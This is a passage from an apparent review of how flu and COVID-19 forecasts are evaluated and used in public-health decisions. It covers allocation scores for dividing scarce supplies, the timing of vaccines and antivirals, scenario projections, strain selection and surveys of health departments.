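CMU-TimeSeries showed the reverse pattern, consistently doing well on the allocation score but ranking only in the middle on WIS. It missed too many weeks to be included in the averages. Officials who saw only a public ranking based on WIS would have had little reason to notice the model.

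### When nobody knows how large the supply will be

Officials may have to choose a forecasting model before they know how much they will have to distribute. For this case, Gerding and colleagues propose an integrated allocation score, which averages the score over many possible supplies:

integrated score = sum over supplies K of (weight of K) × (allocation score at K)

The weights reflect how likely, or how important, each supply level is. The analysis of the January 3 forecasts used supply levels from 200 to 60,000 units, in steps of 200, and two sets of weights. One set followed a bell curve centered on 15,000 units and cut off at 5,000 and 25,000. The other weighted every supply level equally.

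| Basis for the division | Score at 15,000 | Integrated, centered on 15,000 | Integrated, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 774 | 326 |
| Population | 865 | 1,029 | 366 |
| Forecast Hub's ensemble | 873 | 1,067 | 438 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 1,216 | 1,097 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 1,141 | 418 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 1,566 | 1,214 |

CU-select stayed in first place, and population beat the ensemble on all three measures that week. Some of the other positions changed a great deal when every supply counted equally. USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third among the ten forecasts at a supply of 15,000 to seventh, and JHUAPL-Gecko moved ahead of the ensemble.

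Equal weights are convenient, but like an even average over all cost-loss ratios, they count implausible values as much as plausible ones. Few officials would consider supplies of 200 units and 60,000 units equally plausible. If the stockpile holds somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 units, the score should cover only that range.

### Population as a benchmark

The CDC also divided antivirals by population in the early weeks of the 2009 flu pandemic, when it sent out 11 million of the 50 million courses in the federal stockpile, according to *Optimizing Tactics for use of the U.S. Antiviral Strategic National Stockpile* (Dimitrov, Goll and colleagues, 2009). The researchers simulated the pandemic in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas to see whether later shipments should follow the number of current infections instead. They used a computer search to find the best monthly schedule, including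 how many courses to release and whether to divide them by population or current infections. The resulting schedule mostly used population, and the researchers concluded that shipments based on infections were "probably unnecessary".

This supports division by population less than it seems to. A follow-up paper, *Optimizing Tactics for Use of the U.S. Antiviral Strategic National Stockpile* (Dimitrov, Goll and colleagues, 2011), found that once the states had the 31 million courses already in place, an unlimited further supply would have made very little difference. The drugs were hardly scarce, so it didn't matter much how officials divided them. For more contagious strains, the size and timing of shipments mattered more. The simulated antivirals also slowed the spread of flu, which the allocation score doesn't allow for, and the comparison was with division by current infections, not by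 forecasts.

In the Omicron test, dividing supplies by population probably worked well because the wave reached most of the country within a few weeks. Flu can spread much less evenly. In the peak week of 2025–26, the New York region had 15.0 admissions per 100,000 people, about four times the California region's 3.4. Two hypothetical states with those rates and ten million people each might have 1,500 antiviral courses to share.

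| | State with the high rate | State with the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a course | 1,500 | 340 |
| Courses sent, by population | 750 | 750 |
| Result | 750 short | 410 left over |

The allocation score is 410, or 27% of the supply. Allocating by population on January 3, 2022 scored 6% of the supply. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses two states with very different rates, but it suggests that flu forecasts could have more room to improve on allocation by population than COVID-19 forecasts did. The hardest baseline to beat might then be last week's admissions, which would already show most of the gap between the two states.

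Dividing supplies by population also has the advantage that any governor can check the result, which few could do if it came from an ensemble of forecasts. No score measures this advantage, but Gerding and colleagues note that officials are under great pressure to keep the evidence for their choices transparent.

### From hospital admissions to actual supplies

The official and the 15,000 units are hypothetical. Gerding and colleagues say the match between admissions and need may be "overly simplistic and artificially direct". Most hospital patients don't need a ventilator, for example, and the share who do may be higher in a state with an older population. States also have their own stocks, so the relevant need is what those stocks don't cover. To apply the score to ventilators, an analyst would have to add a model that converts forecast admissions into forecast ventilator needs, and that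 model would have its own uncertainty.

The method also treats each day as a separate decision. A ventilator sent to Ohio on Monday may still be in use there two weeks later, when the need is greater in Florida. A good division for one date may therefore be poor for the whole wave, particularly if moving equipment takes several days. The method does not apply to vaccines because they can prevent some of the need that the forecast predicts.

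The score also doesn't measure fairness. Because it adds up unmet need across the country, a shortage shared by many states counts the same as one of the same size that falls on a single state. In the two-place example with a supply of 5, sending everything to the second place would leave the first with nothing, but total unmet need would still be 6 and the score would still be 0.

An analyst could give more weight to unmet need in states with more vulnerable populations. Under the best division, each state's chance of running short, multiplied by its weight, would then be the same. A state whose unmet need counted double would have a 10% chance of running short when the others had a 20% chance. The calculation is easy, but someone would have to choose and defend the weights. Some ideas of fairness, such as guaranteeing every state a minimum supply, would need a separate rule.

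The score also assumes that officials act on the forecast alone, but in practice they combine it with hospital reports and their own judgment. A forecast with a worse score could therefore help them more than one with a better score if it contained more information they didn't already have. Researchers could measure how much a forecast helps by asking officials to divide a supply before and after seeing it, then scoring both divisions.

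### Asking forecasters for the division itself

Gerding and colleagues acknowledge a technical flaw in their test. The allocation score is proper if forecasters know about it in advance, but the teams in the Omicron test submitted their forecasts long before anyone thought of scoring them this way. They also submitted only 23 quantiles for each state, and the best division usually falls between two of those quantiles or beyond the highest or lowest one. The researchers therefore had to fill in the rest of each forecast by drawing a smooth curve between the quantiles and assuming that the probabilities outside them followed a bell curve.

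If a team believed that very high admissions were more likely than a bell curve implies, Gerding and colleagues would have calculated a different division from the one the team's full forecast called for. The team could then have expected a better score by submitting quantiles that didn't match its beliefs, which makes the score improper. The researchers found that these discrepancies seemed fairly small between the submitted quantiles but could be severe beyond them. The allocation scores in the Omicron test are therefore a demonstration of the method, and small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

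Organizers could make the score proper by announcing it, the size of the supply and the method of filling in the gaps before teams submit anything, but this could make the forecasts unreliable for other users. A team could obtain the division it wanted by submitting each state's share as its median forecast for that state, even if it expected far more or far fewer patients. Gerding and colleagues suggest that organizers ask each team directly for its recommended division at one or more supply levels, alongside the usual quantiles. Teams would have to submit more numbers, and organizers would have to give them software to calculate the divisions, but officials could use the recommendations as they stand.

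### What a flu test would need

Later work on the value of forecasts hasn't filled the gap for flu. *From metric to action*, which offers another way to connect forecasts with public-health decisions, also uses COVID-19 as its example. In its analysis of weekly cases, ensembles were often, but not always, the most valuable forecasts, which fits the Omicron results.

Gerlee and colleagues doubt that the allocation score suits seasonal flu. They describe dividing limited resources as a problem of the COVID-19 pandemic, and say that officials in a flu season face "a different dilemma", which is whether to prepare at all. That is probably true of most winters, but antivirals ran short in some places in 2017–18, and the CDC still lists allocating them among the uses of its forecasts. The score would also suit a state health department dividing a small reserve of drugs or staff among its own hospitals,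 though forecasts for such small areas tend to be less accurate.

The data needed to test the allocation score on flu forecasts already exist. *Flusion* (2024), a paper on the model that beat the CDC's ensemble in 2023–24, describes FluSight's forecasts, which cover every state and use the same 23 quantiles as the COVID-19 forecasts. Researchers could score several past seasons, with the same caution about scoring forecasts after the fact. They should set the supply close to the need in the busiest weeks, since models would differ little at other amounts, and compare allocations based on the forecasts with allocations based on population and on last week's admissions. For future seasons, FluSight could ask teams to submit a division of, say, 20,000 antiviral courses among the states along with their forecasts.

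## Vaccines and antivirals: decisions that need long notice or change the outcome

Forecasts are harder to use for planning flu vaccination than for planning beds or nurses. Clinics order doses months before FluSight's weekly forecasts begin, and a successful vaccination campaign lowers the admissions that forecasters are trying to predict. Weekly forecasts are easier to use for antivirals, because pharmacies and hospitals can restock during the season.

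### The vaccine calendar

The World Health Organization recommended the viruses for the 2025–26 vaccine in February 2025, and the Food and Drug Administration selected them for the United States in March, according to the CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season*. The CDC reported in its weekly flu update that suppliers had distributed more than 121 million doses by the week ending November 8. It released its first public forecast of the season five weeks later, on December 12. The order and campaign dates in the table are typical dates.

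| Step | Timing for 2025–26 | What a one-to-four-week forecast can change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the strains | February and March 2025 | Nothing |
| Placing the main orders | Winter and spring | Nothing |
| Making and delivering doses | Spring to fall | At most, where the last shipments go |
| Main vaccination campaign | September to November | Very little |
| Late vaccination | December onward | Reminders, extra clinics, where to send leftover doses |

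Even the last step, vaccination itself, takes time to work. *Influenza vaccination*, a guide for European family doctors, puts the delay at about two weeks after a dose. Someone who read the December 12 forecast and got vaccinated the same day would have gained protection around December 26, one day before the peak week ended. That was too late for the surge, but the dose was still worth having because flu kept circulating for months.

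Because of this delay, a weekly forecast is also of little use for estimating what a late campaign would achieve. The CDC's forecast of December 2, 2026 runs to December 19, and a dose given that day starts to protect around December 16. Nearly all the admissions that the dose might prevent come after the forecast ends. An official deciding whether to open extra clinics needs to know how much of the season remains, so a forecast of the peak week would help more than one of next week's admissions.

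### Restocking antivirals

Antivirals work best when patients start them within about two days of falling ill, so pharmacies need to have the drugs in stock before patients arrive. A state that wants a large stockpile has to order it months ahead, as with vaccine. During the season, though, wholesalers can usually deliver more within days or a few weeks, a period that a weekly forecast covers, and hospitals can share what they have.

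A forecast of hospital admissions doesn't directly predict how many antiviral courses a state will need, because most people who take antivirals never go to the hospital. *Influenza Activity in the United States* (Budd, 2026) gives the CDC's preliminary estimates for 2025–26 as at least 32 million illnesses and 380,000 hospitalizations, or about 84 illnesses per hospitalization. In the invented December forecast for a state, the median was 420 admissions and the 90% quantile was 620. At 84 illnesses per admission, and if one in ten people who are ill takes an antiviral, the state would need about 3,500 courses at the median and 5,200 at the 90% quantile.

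Unopened antiviral courses keep for years, so a spare one costs much less than an idle nurse shift. By the advance-purchase rule, a pharmacy or health department should therefore stock up to a high quantile of forecast demand. It should also order a little earlier than the admissions forecast implies, because people need the drugs several days before the sickest of them reach a hospital.

Drug resistance would change this calculation, but it has been rare. The CDC found mutations linked to weaker drug effects in only 12 of the 5,078 viruses it tested for resistance to the main class of flu antivirals in 2024–25. In 2025–26, all 1,729 H3N2 viruses tested were sensitive to antivirals, according to *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* (2026).

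### Choosing when to vaccinate

Planners can use records of past epidemics to set the date of a vaccination campaign, but they can't use weekly forecasts for this. In *Timing of seasonal influenza epidemics for 25 countries in Africa during 2010-19*, Igboh, Roguski and colleagues (2023) used laboratory results from 503,609 patient samples, 15% of them positive for flu. They counted an epidemic as starting in the first of at least three weeks when the share of positive samples was above that year's average. They identified 248 epidemics and sorted them by season.

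| When epidemics came | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| October to March | 6 | Egypt, Morocco |
| Mostly October to March | 8 | Nigeria, Senegal |
| Mostly April to September | 3 | Ghana, Kenya |
| April to September | 3 | South Africa, Zambia |
| No clear pattern | 5 | DR Congo, Rwanda |

Gerding and colleagues cite the study by Igboh and colleagues as a case where officials used estimates of season onset to develop national vaccination strategies, but Igboh and colleagues say only that the epidemic periods could guide vaccine timing. Their study provides a historical baseline rather than a forecast, because it defines onset using the average for the whole year, which nobody knows until the year is over. In Egypt or South Africa, that baseline may be all a planner needs. A forecast several months ahead would be more valuable in the 11 countries with occasional out-of-season epidemics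 and the five with no pattern. Timing near the equator remained much more varied than elsewhere after the pandemic, according to *Global influenza epidemiology after 2020*.

Vaccinating as early as possible is a risky answer to this uncertainty, because protection may fade after about six months. In western Turkey, epidemics between 2003 and 2016 started as early as November and peaked as late as early April, according to *Influenza surveillance in Western Turkey in the era of quadrivalent vaccines*. A dose given in mid-September would be almost seven months old at an April peak, but one given in late November would come after the start of an early season. The researchers thought vaccinating too late could be the worse mistake.

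The usual dates of flu epidemics can also drift. *Important changes in the timing of influenza epidemics* covered more than 600,000 cases in 38 countries between 1996 and 2016. The peak moved later by 2.8 days a season in Spain and earlier by 3.5 days in Russia. Over 20 seasons, that would add up to eight weeks in Spain and ten in Russia, so a campaign date that suited either country in 1996 could have been badly wrong by 2016.

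Something similar may be happening in the United States. According to Budd, flu peaked in December in three of the five seasons since the COVID-19 pandemic, but in November or December in only five of the 22 seasons before it. Three early peaks in five years could be chance, since at the old rate three or more would occur about one time in 12, but they are a reason not to let the main campaign run late.

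Timing data may also help officials decide whom to vaccinate first. *Characterization of influenza seasonality in China, 2010–2018* divides mainland China into four regions with different flu seasons. Within regions, epidemics began at significantly different times across age groups and city sizes. Officials could start with the groups that usually fall ill first, though earlier illness alone doesn't prove that vaccinating those groups would protect everyone else.

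None of these studies measured whether better timing prevented illness. A simple first step would be to measure the share of doses given at least two weeks before the season began. *An evaluation of an influenza vaccination campaign targeting pregnant women* compared vaccination dates with the start of each season at 27 clinics in South Africa from 2015 to 2018. The same comparison could show how many more doses would have been on time if a clinic had followed a forecast instead of its usual calendar.

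### When a forecast changes what happens

Suppose a health department will run a late vaccination campaign if a forecast puts admissions for the rest of the winter above 3,800. Without a campaign there would be 4,000. The campaign would reach a quarter of those 4,000 people in time and prevent 30% of their admissions, about the effectiveness that Budd gives for adults in 2025–26. It would therefore prevent 4,000 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 300 admissions.

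| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast admissions | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| Vaccination campaign | Goes ahead | Doesn't happen |
| Admissions that follow | 3,700 | 4,000 |
| Error | 300 too high | 300 too low |

An accuracy score based on the size of the error would rate the forecasts equally, though the campaign triggered by Forecast A kept 300 people out of the hospital. No single number could have been right, because any forecast above 3,800 leads to 3,700 admissions and any forecast of 3,800 or less leads to 4,000. A forecaster who knows about the campaign can't correct the forecast by lowering it to 3,700, because then the campaign won't happen.

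The effect is probably small for real flu forecasts. The 300 admissions are 7.5% of the total, while the top of the CDC's range for a single week in December 2026 was nearly four times the bottom. Vaccination also takes effect too slowly to change admissions in most of the weeks that FluSight covers. If a forecast turns out to be twice the observed figure, a late vaccination campaign is very unlikely to be the reason, and forecasters shouldn't blame the campaign without evidence of how many people it reached. The problem is more serious for forecasts of a whole season, or if people respond to a warning more quickly, such as by staying home.

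Gerding and colleagues left vaccines out of the allocation score for the same reason. To score a division of vaccine doses, an analyst would have to know how many patients each state would have had under every other division. Surveillance data record only what happened under one. Antivirals that keep outpatients from needing a hospital pose the same problem, so the score is better suited to courses for patients already in the hospital.

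### Projections for different levels of vaccination

Forecasters can avoid the problem by using scenario projections, which here would give two answers, 4,000 admissions without a campaign and 3,700 with one. Neither number depends on what officials decide, and the difference between them is what officials need to know.

In 2022, the Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of US modeling teams that had worked on COVID-19, began making such projections for flu. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2024) write in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that scenarios usually combine something officials can influence, such as vaccine coverage, with something they can't, such as which virus spreads. For 2022–23, the teams modeled higher and lower vaccine impact at two levels of existing immunity. Borchering, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2024) report in *Responding to the Return of Influenza in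 the United States* that, in the early projections, a peak as high as in the larger pre-pandemic seasons was plausible if immunity was low, and that higher vaccine coverage and effectiveness would reduce it substantially.

The clearest examples of scenarios influencing a vaccine decision come from COVID-19, not flu. In November 2021, the CDC's vaccine advisers used the hub's projections in deciding to recommend vaccination for children aged 5 to 11. The teams had estimated that vaccinating this group would prevent 7–9% of cases, hospitalizations and deaths across all ages over that winter. Loo and colleagues also say that projections for the Delta variant helped officials plan even though they scored poorly on accuracy. A model can estimate the effect of vaccination correctly even when it gets the total wrong. But many of these researchers helped run the hub, so their claim that inaccurate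 projections were useful needs independent support.

### Checking a scenario that didn't happen

A projection for 60% vaccine uptake is hard to check if actual uptake was 50%. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, divide the difference between projection and outcome into two parts:

projection − outcome = (projection − what 60% uptake would have produced) + (what 60% uptake would have produced − outcome)

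The first part is the model's own error, and the second arises because actual conditions differed from the scenario. Suppose the model projected 10,000 admissions at 60% uptake, and 10,000 people were admitted at 50% uptake. If 60% uptake would have produced 9,500 admissions, the projection was 500 too high, but lower uptake hid the error by raising admissions to the projected number. A planner who trusted this model would underestimate what extra vaccination could achieve.

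Bay, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of stochastic trajectory-based epidemic models using the energy score*, tested the hub's flu projections for 2023–24. There were six scenarios, combining high, usual or low vaccine coverage with a season dominated by either H3N2 or H1N1 flu. Each team submitted 100 simulated seasons for every scenario and place. The energy score measures how far these are from the real season, on average, and then subtracts half the average distance between the simulated seasons themselves:

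energy score = average distance to the real season − ½ × average distance between simulated seasons

Unlike the weighted interval score (WIS), the energy score evaluates a season as a whole. To show the difference, the researchers simulated epidemics and then shuffled the values within each week, which made the smooth curves jagged without changing the weekly quantiles. Both versions had an average WIS of 3,521.6, but the realistic, smooth curves had a better energy score (749.6, compared with 829.9; lower is better). A hospital that needs to know how long a surge might last would want a score that reflects this difference.

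Bay and colleagues compared six models with a simple baseline that forecast four weeks ahead and used new data every week. In most scenarios, their own group's model scored about the same as the baseline or slightly worse, which is respectable for projections that began in early September and received no updates. But planners need to see scenario projections compared with the record of past winters, because that is the alternative they have in September, when December's forecasts don't exist yet.

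The test is even less informative about vaccination, because it compared all six scenarios with the same real winter. H1N1 dominated that winter, so the three H3N2 scenarios never happened, and a model could have scored badly on them without being wrong. The scores mix the two kinds of error that Howerton and Lessler distinguish, and they don't show whether the models correctly estimated the effect of higher uptake.

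Howerton and Lessler consider three ways to improve the evaluation of scenario projections. An analyst can score only the scenarios that came close to reality, but must decide how close they have to be and learns nothing about the others. Teams can rerun their models with each state's actual vaccine uptake to show how the errors change as uptake rises, but this works only if they don't use what they have since learned about the season. Or the analyst can use differences between states to estimate what admissions would have been at the uptake each scenario assumed. Howerton and Lessler prefer the third method where a good statistical model is possible, and suggest checking it against the second.

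For flu, a good statistical model may be hard to build. States with high vaccine uptake may also have older residents or better access to hospitals, and an analyst who doesn't allow for this will misjudge the vaccine's effect. Howerton and Lessler demonstrated the methods on a simulated outbreak in 50 places, where they knew the right answer, not on the hub's flu projections.

Scenarios can also be too far apart to help with capacity planning. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected anything from a 31% fall to a 55% rise in combined hospitalizations, depending on vaccine uptake and the variants in circulation. A hospital system with 1,000 such patients the year before would have had to plan for 690 to 1,550. One way to narrow the range is to discard simulated seasons as they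 stop matching the incoming data. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* tests this method on the hub's flu projections for 2023–24 and 2024–25. The method could help with decisions during the winter, but it would come too late for vaccine orders.

### Forecasting which strain will spread

The WHO's choice in February depends on another kind of flu forecast, which predicts the mix of viruses next winter instead of the number of patients. An evaluator can compare the predicted shares with genetic sequences from the season. To judge a vaccine, the evaluator also needs to know how well the antibodies it produces recognize each virus. A simplified score multiplies each strain's share of infections by the strength of that match, from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. Here are two invented vaccine candidates and two strains:

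| | Match with strain X | Match with strain Y | Score if X causes 70% of infections | Score if X causes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The better candidate depends on which strain spreads, and manufacturers need the answer before anyone can know.

In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced VaxSeer, an AI system that predicts both the shares and the matches. They scored its vaccine choices for ten past seasons by combining data on which viruses had circulated with laboratory measurements of the match. VaxSeer's H3N2 choices scored better than the WHO's in nine of the ten seasons, and its H1N1 choices did at least as well in six. This is good evidence that VaxSeer could improve the match, but it doesn't show how many illnesses its choices would have prevented, because nobody received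 the vaccines it would have picked.

### Subclade K and the limits of a good match

The 2025–26 season showed how loosely laboratory match and protection can be related. The H3N2 part of the vaccine came from a branch of the virus called J.2, a sensible choice given that J.2 made up 74% of the H3N2 viruses that the CDC sequenced in 2024–25. Then subclade K, a new offshoot with several important mutations, took over. Budd gives the US results:

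| Measure, 2025–26 | Result |
|---|---|
| H3N2 viruses that belonged to subclade K | 93% |
| Tested H3N2 viruses that closely matched the vaccine reference virus | 2% |
| Effectiveness against hospitalization, children | 41% |
| Effectiveness against hospitalization, adults | 30% |
| Effectiveness against outpatient visits, children | 38–41% |
| Effectiveness against outpatient visits, adults | 22–34% |

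The vaccine gave less protection than in recent seasons but still a substantial amount, although someone who saw only the 2% might have expected it to be nearly useless. Protection against H1N1 and influenza B can't explain this result. About 80% of the flu viruses detected by public health laboratories that winter were H3N2, so a vaccine that prevented 60% of other flu and no H3N2 would have been only about 12% effective overall.

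Part of the explanation may be how laboratories measure a match. The CDC tests viruses with antibodies from infected ferrets and counts a virus as different if the antibodies' effect falls below a cutoff, whether by a little or a lot. People have usually had flu or flu vaccines before, which gives them a wider range of antibodies. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* reports that vaccinated people's average antibody levels were 1.62 times lower (a 38% drop) against subclade K than against the vaccine virus. That is a much smaller drop than planners might expect from a 2% match.

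A poor vaccine match also does not reliably predict how many beds hospitals will need. The total US hospitalization rate for 2025–26 was lower than in 2024–25, when more than half of the H3N2 viruses tested had matched the vaccine well. Subclade K also dominated in Britain, where flu activity over the whole season was lower than the year before, according to *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* (2026). However, US children aged 5 to 17 had their highest hospitalization rate on record, so a children's hospital and a general hospital could have drawn opposite conclusions about the season's severity.

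The 2026–27 vaccine contains a subclade K virus. Huddleston, Chang and colleagues (2026) prepared the projections in *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2026 to February 2027* for the meeting that chose the new strains. After this winter, researchers can check those projections against the viruses that spread. Measuring the benefit of the new choice will be harder. If the old vaccine would have prevented 30% of admissions among vaccinated adults and the new one prevents 40%, the new choice prevents 100 more admissions for every 1,000 that would have occurred among those adults without vaccination. But researchers would have to estimate the 30%, since nobody will get the old vaccine this year.

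## What health departments do with flu forecasts

The 2014 review *Influenza Forecasting in Human Populations* proposed pilot studies in health departments to test whether flu forecasts were accurate and whether staff accepted them. Researchers have since published far more accuracy scores than studies of forecast users.

There are four kinds of evidence about forecast users. Officials may know that forecasts exist (awareness) or say that they use them (stated use). A record may show that a forecast changed what they did (a changed decision). A comparison may show that fewer people fell ill, or that a department spent less, because of the forecast (a measured effect). Even heavy use doesn't prove that forecasts have value, because a department could open FluSight's forecasts every week for years and still do what it would have done without them.

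### Awareness and stated use

For *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling in Public Health* (2018), Doms, Kramer and Shaman emailed a survey to members of three national public health organizations in 2015. They analyzed answers from 39 people. All of them dealt with flu outbreaks in their work, and all but one worked for government.

| | Respondents, out of 39 |
|---|---|
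| Knew that flu forecasts existed | 25 (64%) |
| Had seen a flu forecast in the past year | 18 (46%) |
| Used models of any kind at work | 18 (46%) |
| Communicated directly with modelers | 8 (21%) |
| Had accessed Columbia University's flu forecasts, or had colleagues who had | 7 (18%) |
| Had used Columbia's forecasts in a decision | 2 (5%) |

One of the two people in the last row said that the forecasts had changed how they communicated with the public and had influenced preparations at a healthcare facility. The other said only that the forecasts had supported a regional risk assessment. More than two respondents may have acted on a flu forecast, because the survey asked about decisions only for Columbia's forecasts, which the researchers' own group produced. Most respondents got their flu data or forecasts from the CDC.

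The two groups of 18 aren't the same people. Those who used models were no more likely than the others to know about flu forecasts, so the 46% who used models can't be taken as the share who used forecasts. The survey also didn't define "model" or "use", so looking at a chart once might have counted as using a model.

With only 39 responses, even a random sample would leave the true share of model users anywhere between about 30% and 60%. Doms and colleagues nevertheless think the share was below half, because they assume that people interested in models were more likely to respond. That is plausible, but they don't know how many people received the survey. Some answers are also doubtful, since 13 of the 14 people who listed Google Flu Trends as a source responded after Google had taken it offline.

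Reported use of forecasts was higher in a later survey by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), described in *Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (Poulin and Taylor, 2024). Between March and May 2023, 28 state and territorial agencies answered, and 19 of them (68%) said they used infectious disease forecasts to inform communications and decisions. Of the 18 that said when they used forecasts or similar analyses, ten used them both routinely and in crises, and eight only in crises. Of the 28 agencies, 26 got forecasts from outside, and 11 made some of their own.

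These figures don't show that use of flu forecasts rose after 2015, because ASTHO surveyed agencies instead of individuals, asked about all infectious diseases, and ran its survey after three years of COVID-19. Several agencies did mention flu, and one said it had used forecasts and related analyses to respond to hospital capacity problems during COVID-19 and again in the 2022–23 flu and RSV seasons.

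### Why some departments hold back

Most of the ASTHO respondents who described barriers to using forecasts mentioned a shortage of trained staff. Others doubted the forecasts. One agency made forecasts during the pandemic but stopped, and reported that they were often inaccurate and drew complaints from stakeholders. Another thought the estimates varied too much between models to be very useful.

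*Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling* (2025) reports similar doubts from interviews with 23 people at three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. The interviews covered infectious diseases in general, not flu in particular. The researchers chose only people with some experience using models or forecasts in public health, so their doubts don't come from never having tried them.

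For small departments, a model that combines several counties has enough cases, but its forecast may not describe any one county, while a model for a single county may have too few cases for anyone to trust the result. Privacy rules make this worse, because departments often can't share details about groups of fewer than 11 cases. Some rural health systems still report cases by fax. One state employee said that a small county's whole public health agency might amount to half of one nurse's job, so someone would still have to find time to read even a free and accurate forecast.

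The pandemic also damaged trust. Another state employee thought policymakers shouldn't rely much on forecasts because COVID-19 forecasts, at least, were "still not very good". Flu forecasts have their own record, but a skeptical department has little reason to treat them differently until it sees that record. Similar difficulties exist in Australia, where Muscatello, Chughtai and colleagues (2017) held a workshop with 29 people from government, defense, general practice and universities. They concluded in *Translation of Real-Time Infectious Disease Modeling into Routine Public Health Practice* that practitioners underused modeling and poorly understood what it could do.

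### What users ask for

In Doms and colleagues' 2015 survey, 26 of the 39 respondents wanted models that better addressed public health questions, the most common request. Examples of such questions in the ASTHO responses include what should trigger opening extra hospital capacity and closing it again. Planners can't answer these from accuracy scores, because a trigger depends on how much harm a shortage would do.

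Many users also want local detail. *Enhancing local public health decision-making* describes focus groups on flu forecasts with 16 local health officials and clinicians in a mid-sized metropolitan area in the Northeast. Participants said they used forecasts alongside other information to plan interventions, communicate and allocate resources. They wanted data for smaller areas and for different social groups, and tools that save time gathering information. Sixteen people from one area can't represent the country, but their request for local data matches what the agencies and interviewees said elsewhere.

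Researchers can use an accuracy score to test whether local forecasts are worth making. In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) forecast flu's share of emergency department visits in 173 health service areas, which are groups of counties that largely share hospitals. They compared, over three past seasons, forecasts based on each area's own data with forecasts for its whole state.

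| Weeks ahead | Areas where the local forecast had the better weighted interval score (WIS) | Average reduction in WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 69.4% | 6.5% |

The local forecasts also had more reliable intervals. One week ahead, their 95% intervals contained the outcome 91% of the time, compared with 59% for the state forecasts. But the advantage was smallest three and four weeks ahead, when a hospital still has time to change its rosters.

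Some of the one-week advantage probably comes from where the forecast starts. If flu accounts for 3% of emergency visits across a state but 5% in one city, a forecast that starts from 3% will be wrong for that city from the first week. An official could correct much of this by raising the state forecast to match the latest local figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this adjustment. They also left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people, where the data were noisier, so their results don't resolve the dilemma for small rural departments. Local forecasts helped most in urban areas that make up a small part of a large state.

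Agencies in the ASTHO survey also asked about past performance, and accuracy scores should help most with this request. One agency wanted to see how a model's predictions compared with what happened over time. Relative WIS shows this to specialists, but coverage is easier to explain. With coverage of 86%, for example, a health department could print beside each forecast, "Last winter, about one count in seven fell outside this range." Another agency wanted examples of departments that had used forecasts, including cases that had gone badly. Accuracy scores can't supply such examples because they don't measure what people did with a forecast.

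In the 2015 survey, 20 of the 39 people asked for plain language. Readers can misunderstand a forecast even if it has an excellent score. In the ASTHO survey, 11 of 28 agencies rated their ability to explain a model's uncertainty as low, and five rated it as high. Lutz and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate forecast is useful only if people can interpret it and act on it quickly. They describe research on how many forecasts to show at once and how to show their uncertainty, but this research had produced no clear recommendations by 2019. One way to test a format would be to show officials a forecast and ask them how likely admissions are to exceed a given number of beds.

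The best format may depend on the audience. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people in 46 countries about COVID-19 forecasts, not flu forecasts. In high-income countries, 72% valued an explicit presentation of uncertainty, compared with 23% in low-income countries, but the groups were small and the researchers recruited them largely through professional networks. Interviewees said that whether they believed a forecast depended on their relationship with the forecasters and its relevance to their situation, as well as its statistical sophistication.

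Lead time came up less often than one might expect. The clearest complaint about it in the ASTHO survey came from one agency that thought federal materials on mpox had arrived too late. Evaluators can score each forecast horizon separately, but the scores don't reflect delays in passing a forecast on. If a department takes three days to approve a message based on a forecast that gave 11 to 17 days' notice, the people who receive it have only 8 to 14 days.

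### When forecasters and officials meet

Since 2017, the CDC has worked on forecasting with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), which represents epidemiologists in state and local health departments. According to Lutz and colleagues, the two organizations held monthly meetings where officials and forecasters discussed results, accuracy and ways to present forecasts, and they emailed the weekly forecasts to state and local officials during the flu season. The CDC also used forecasts in talking points for its partners, weekly summaries for its leaders and public messages about the timing of the season.

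Officials can also make forecasts at such meetings. At a CSTE workshop on November 20, 2024, Hoyt and colleagues asked 114 officials, epidemiologists and modelers about the coming flu season in Pennsylvania and gave them five minutes for each question. Weekly hospitalizations peaked at 4,318, more than three times the highest weekly count of the previous three seasons.

| Probability given to | Workshop participants | Simple computer model |
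|---|---|---|
| The peak that occurred | 5% | 7% |
| A peak below 200 | 3% | 21% |
| The actual share of H3 viruses among flu cases (40%) | 25% | 6% |
| An H3 share below 20% | 1% | 38% |

The participants predicted the type of virus much better than the model did, and the height of the peak slightly worse. Hoyt and colleagues call a peak below 200 implausible and credit the participants with giving it little probability, though the peak in 2021–22 was exactly 200. Neither forecast would have given a hospital much warning of a peak of 4,318. The test covered one state and one season, and more advanced models might have done better.

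The participants also explained their reasoning, which a model's output doesn't include. Some expected declining vaccination to make the season worse, and others thought a quiet COVID-19 season would lead to more flu. One wrote that recent peaks had been about 1,000, which was a reasonable guide but turned out to be badly wrong.

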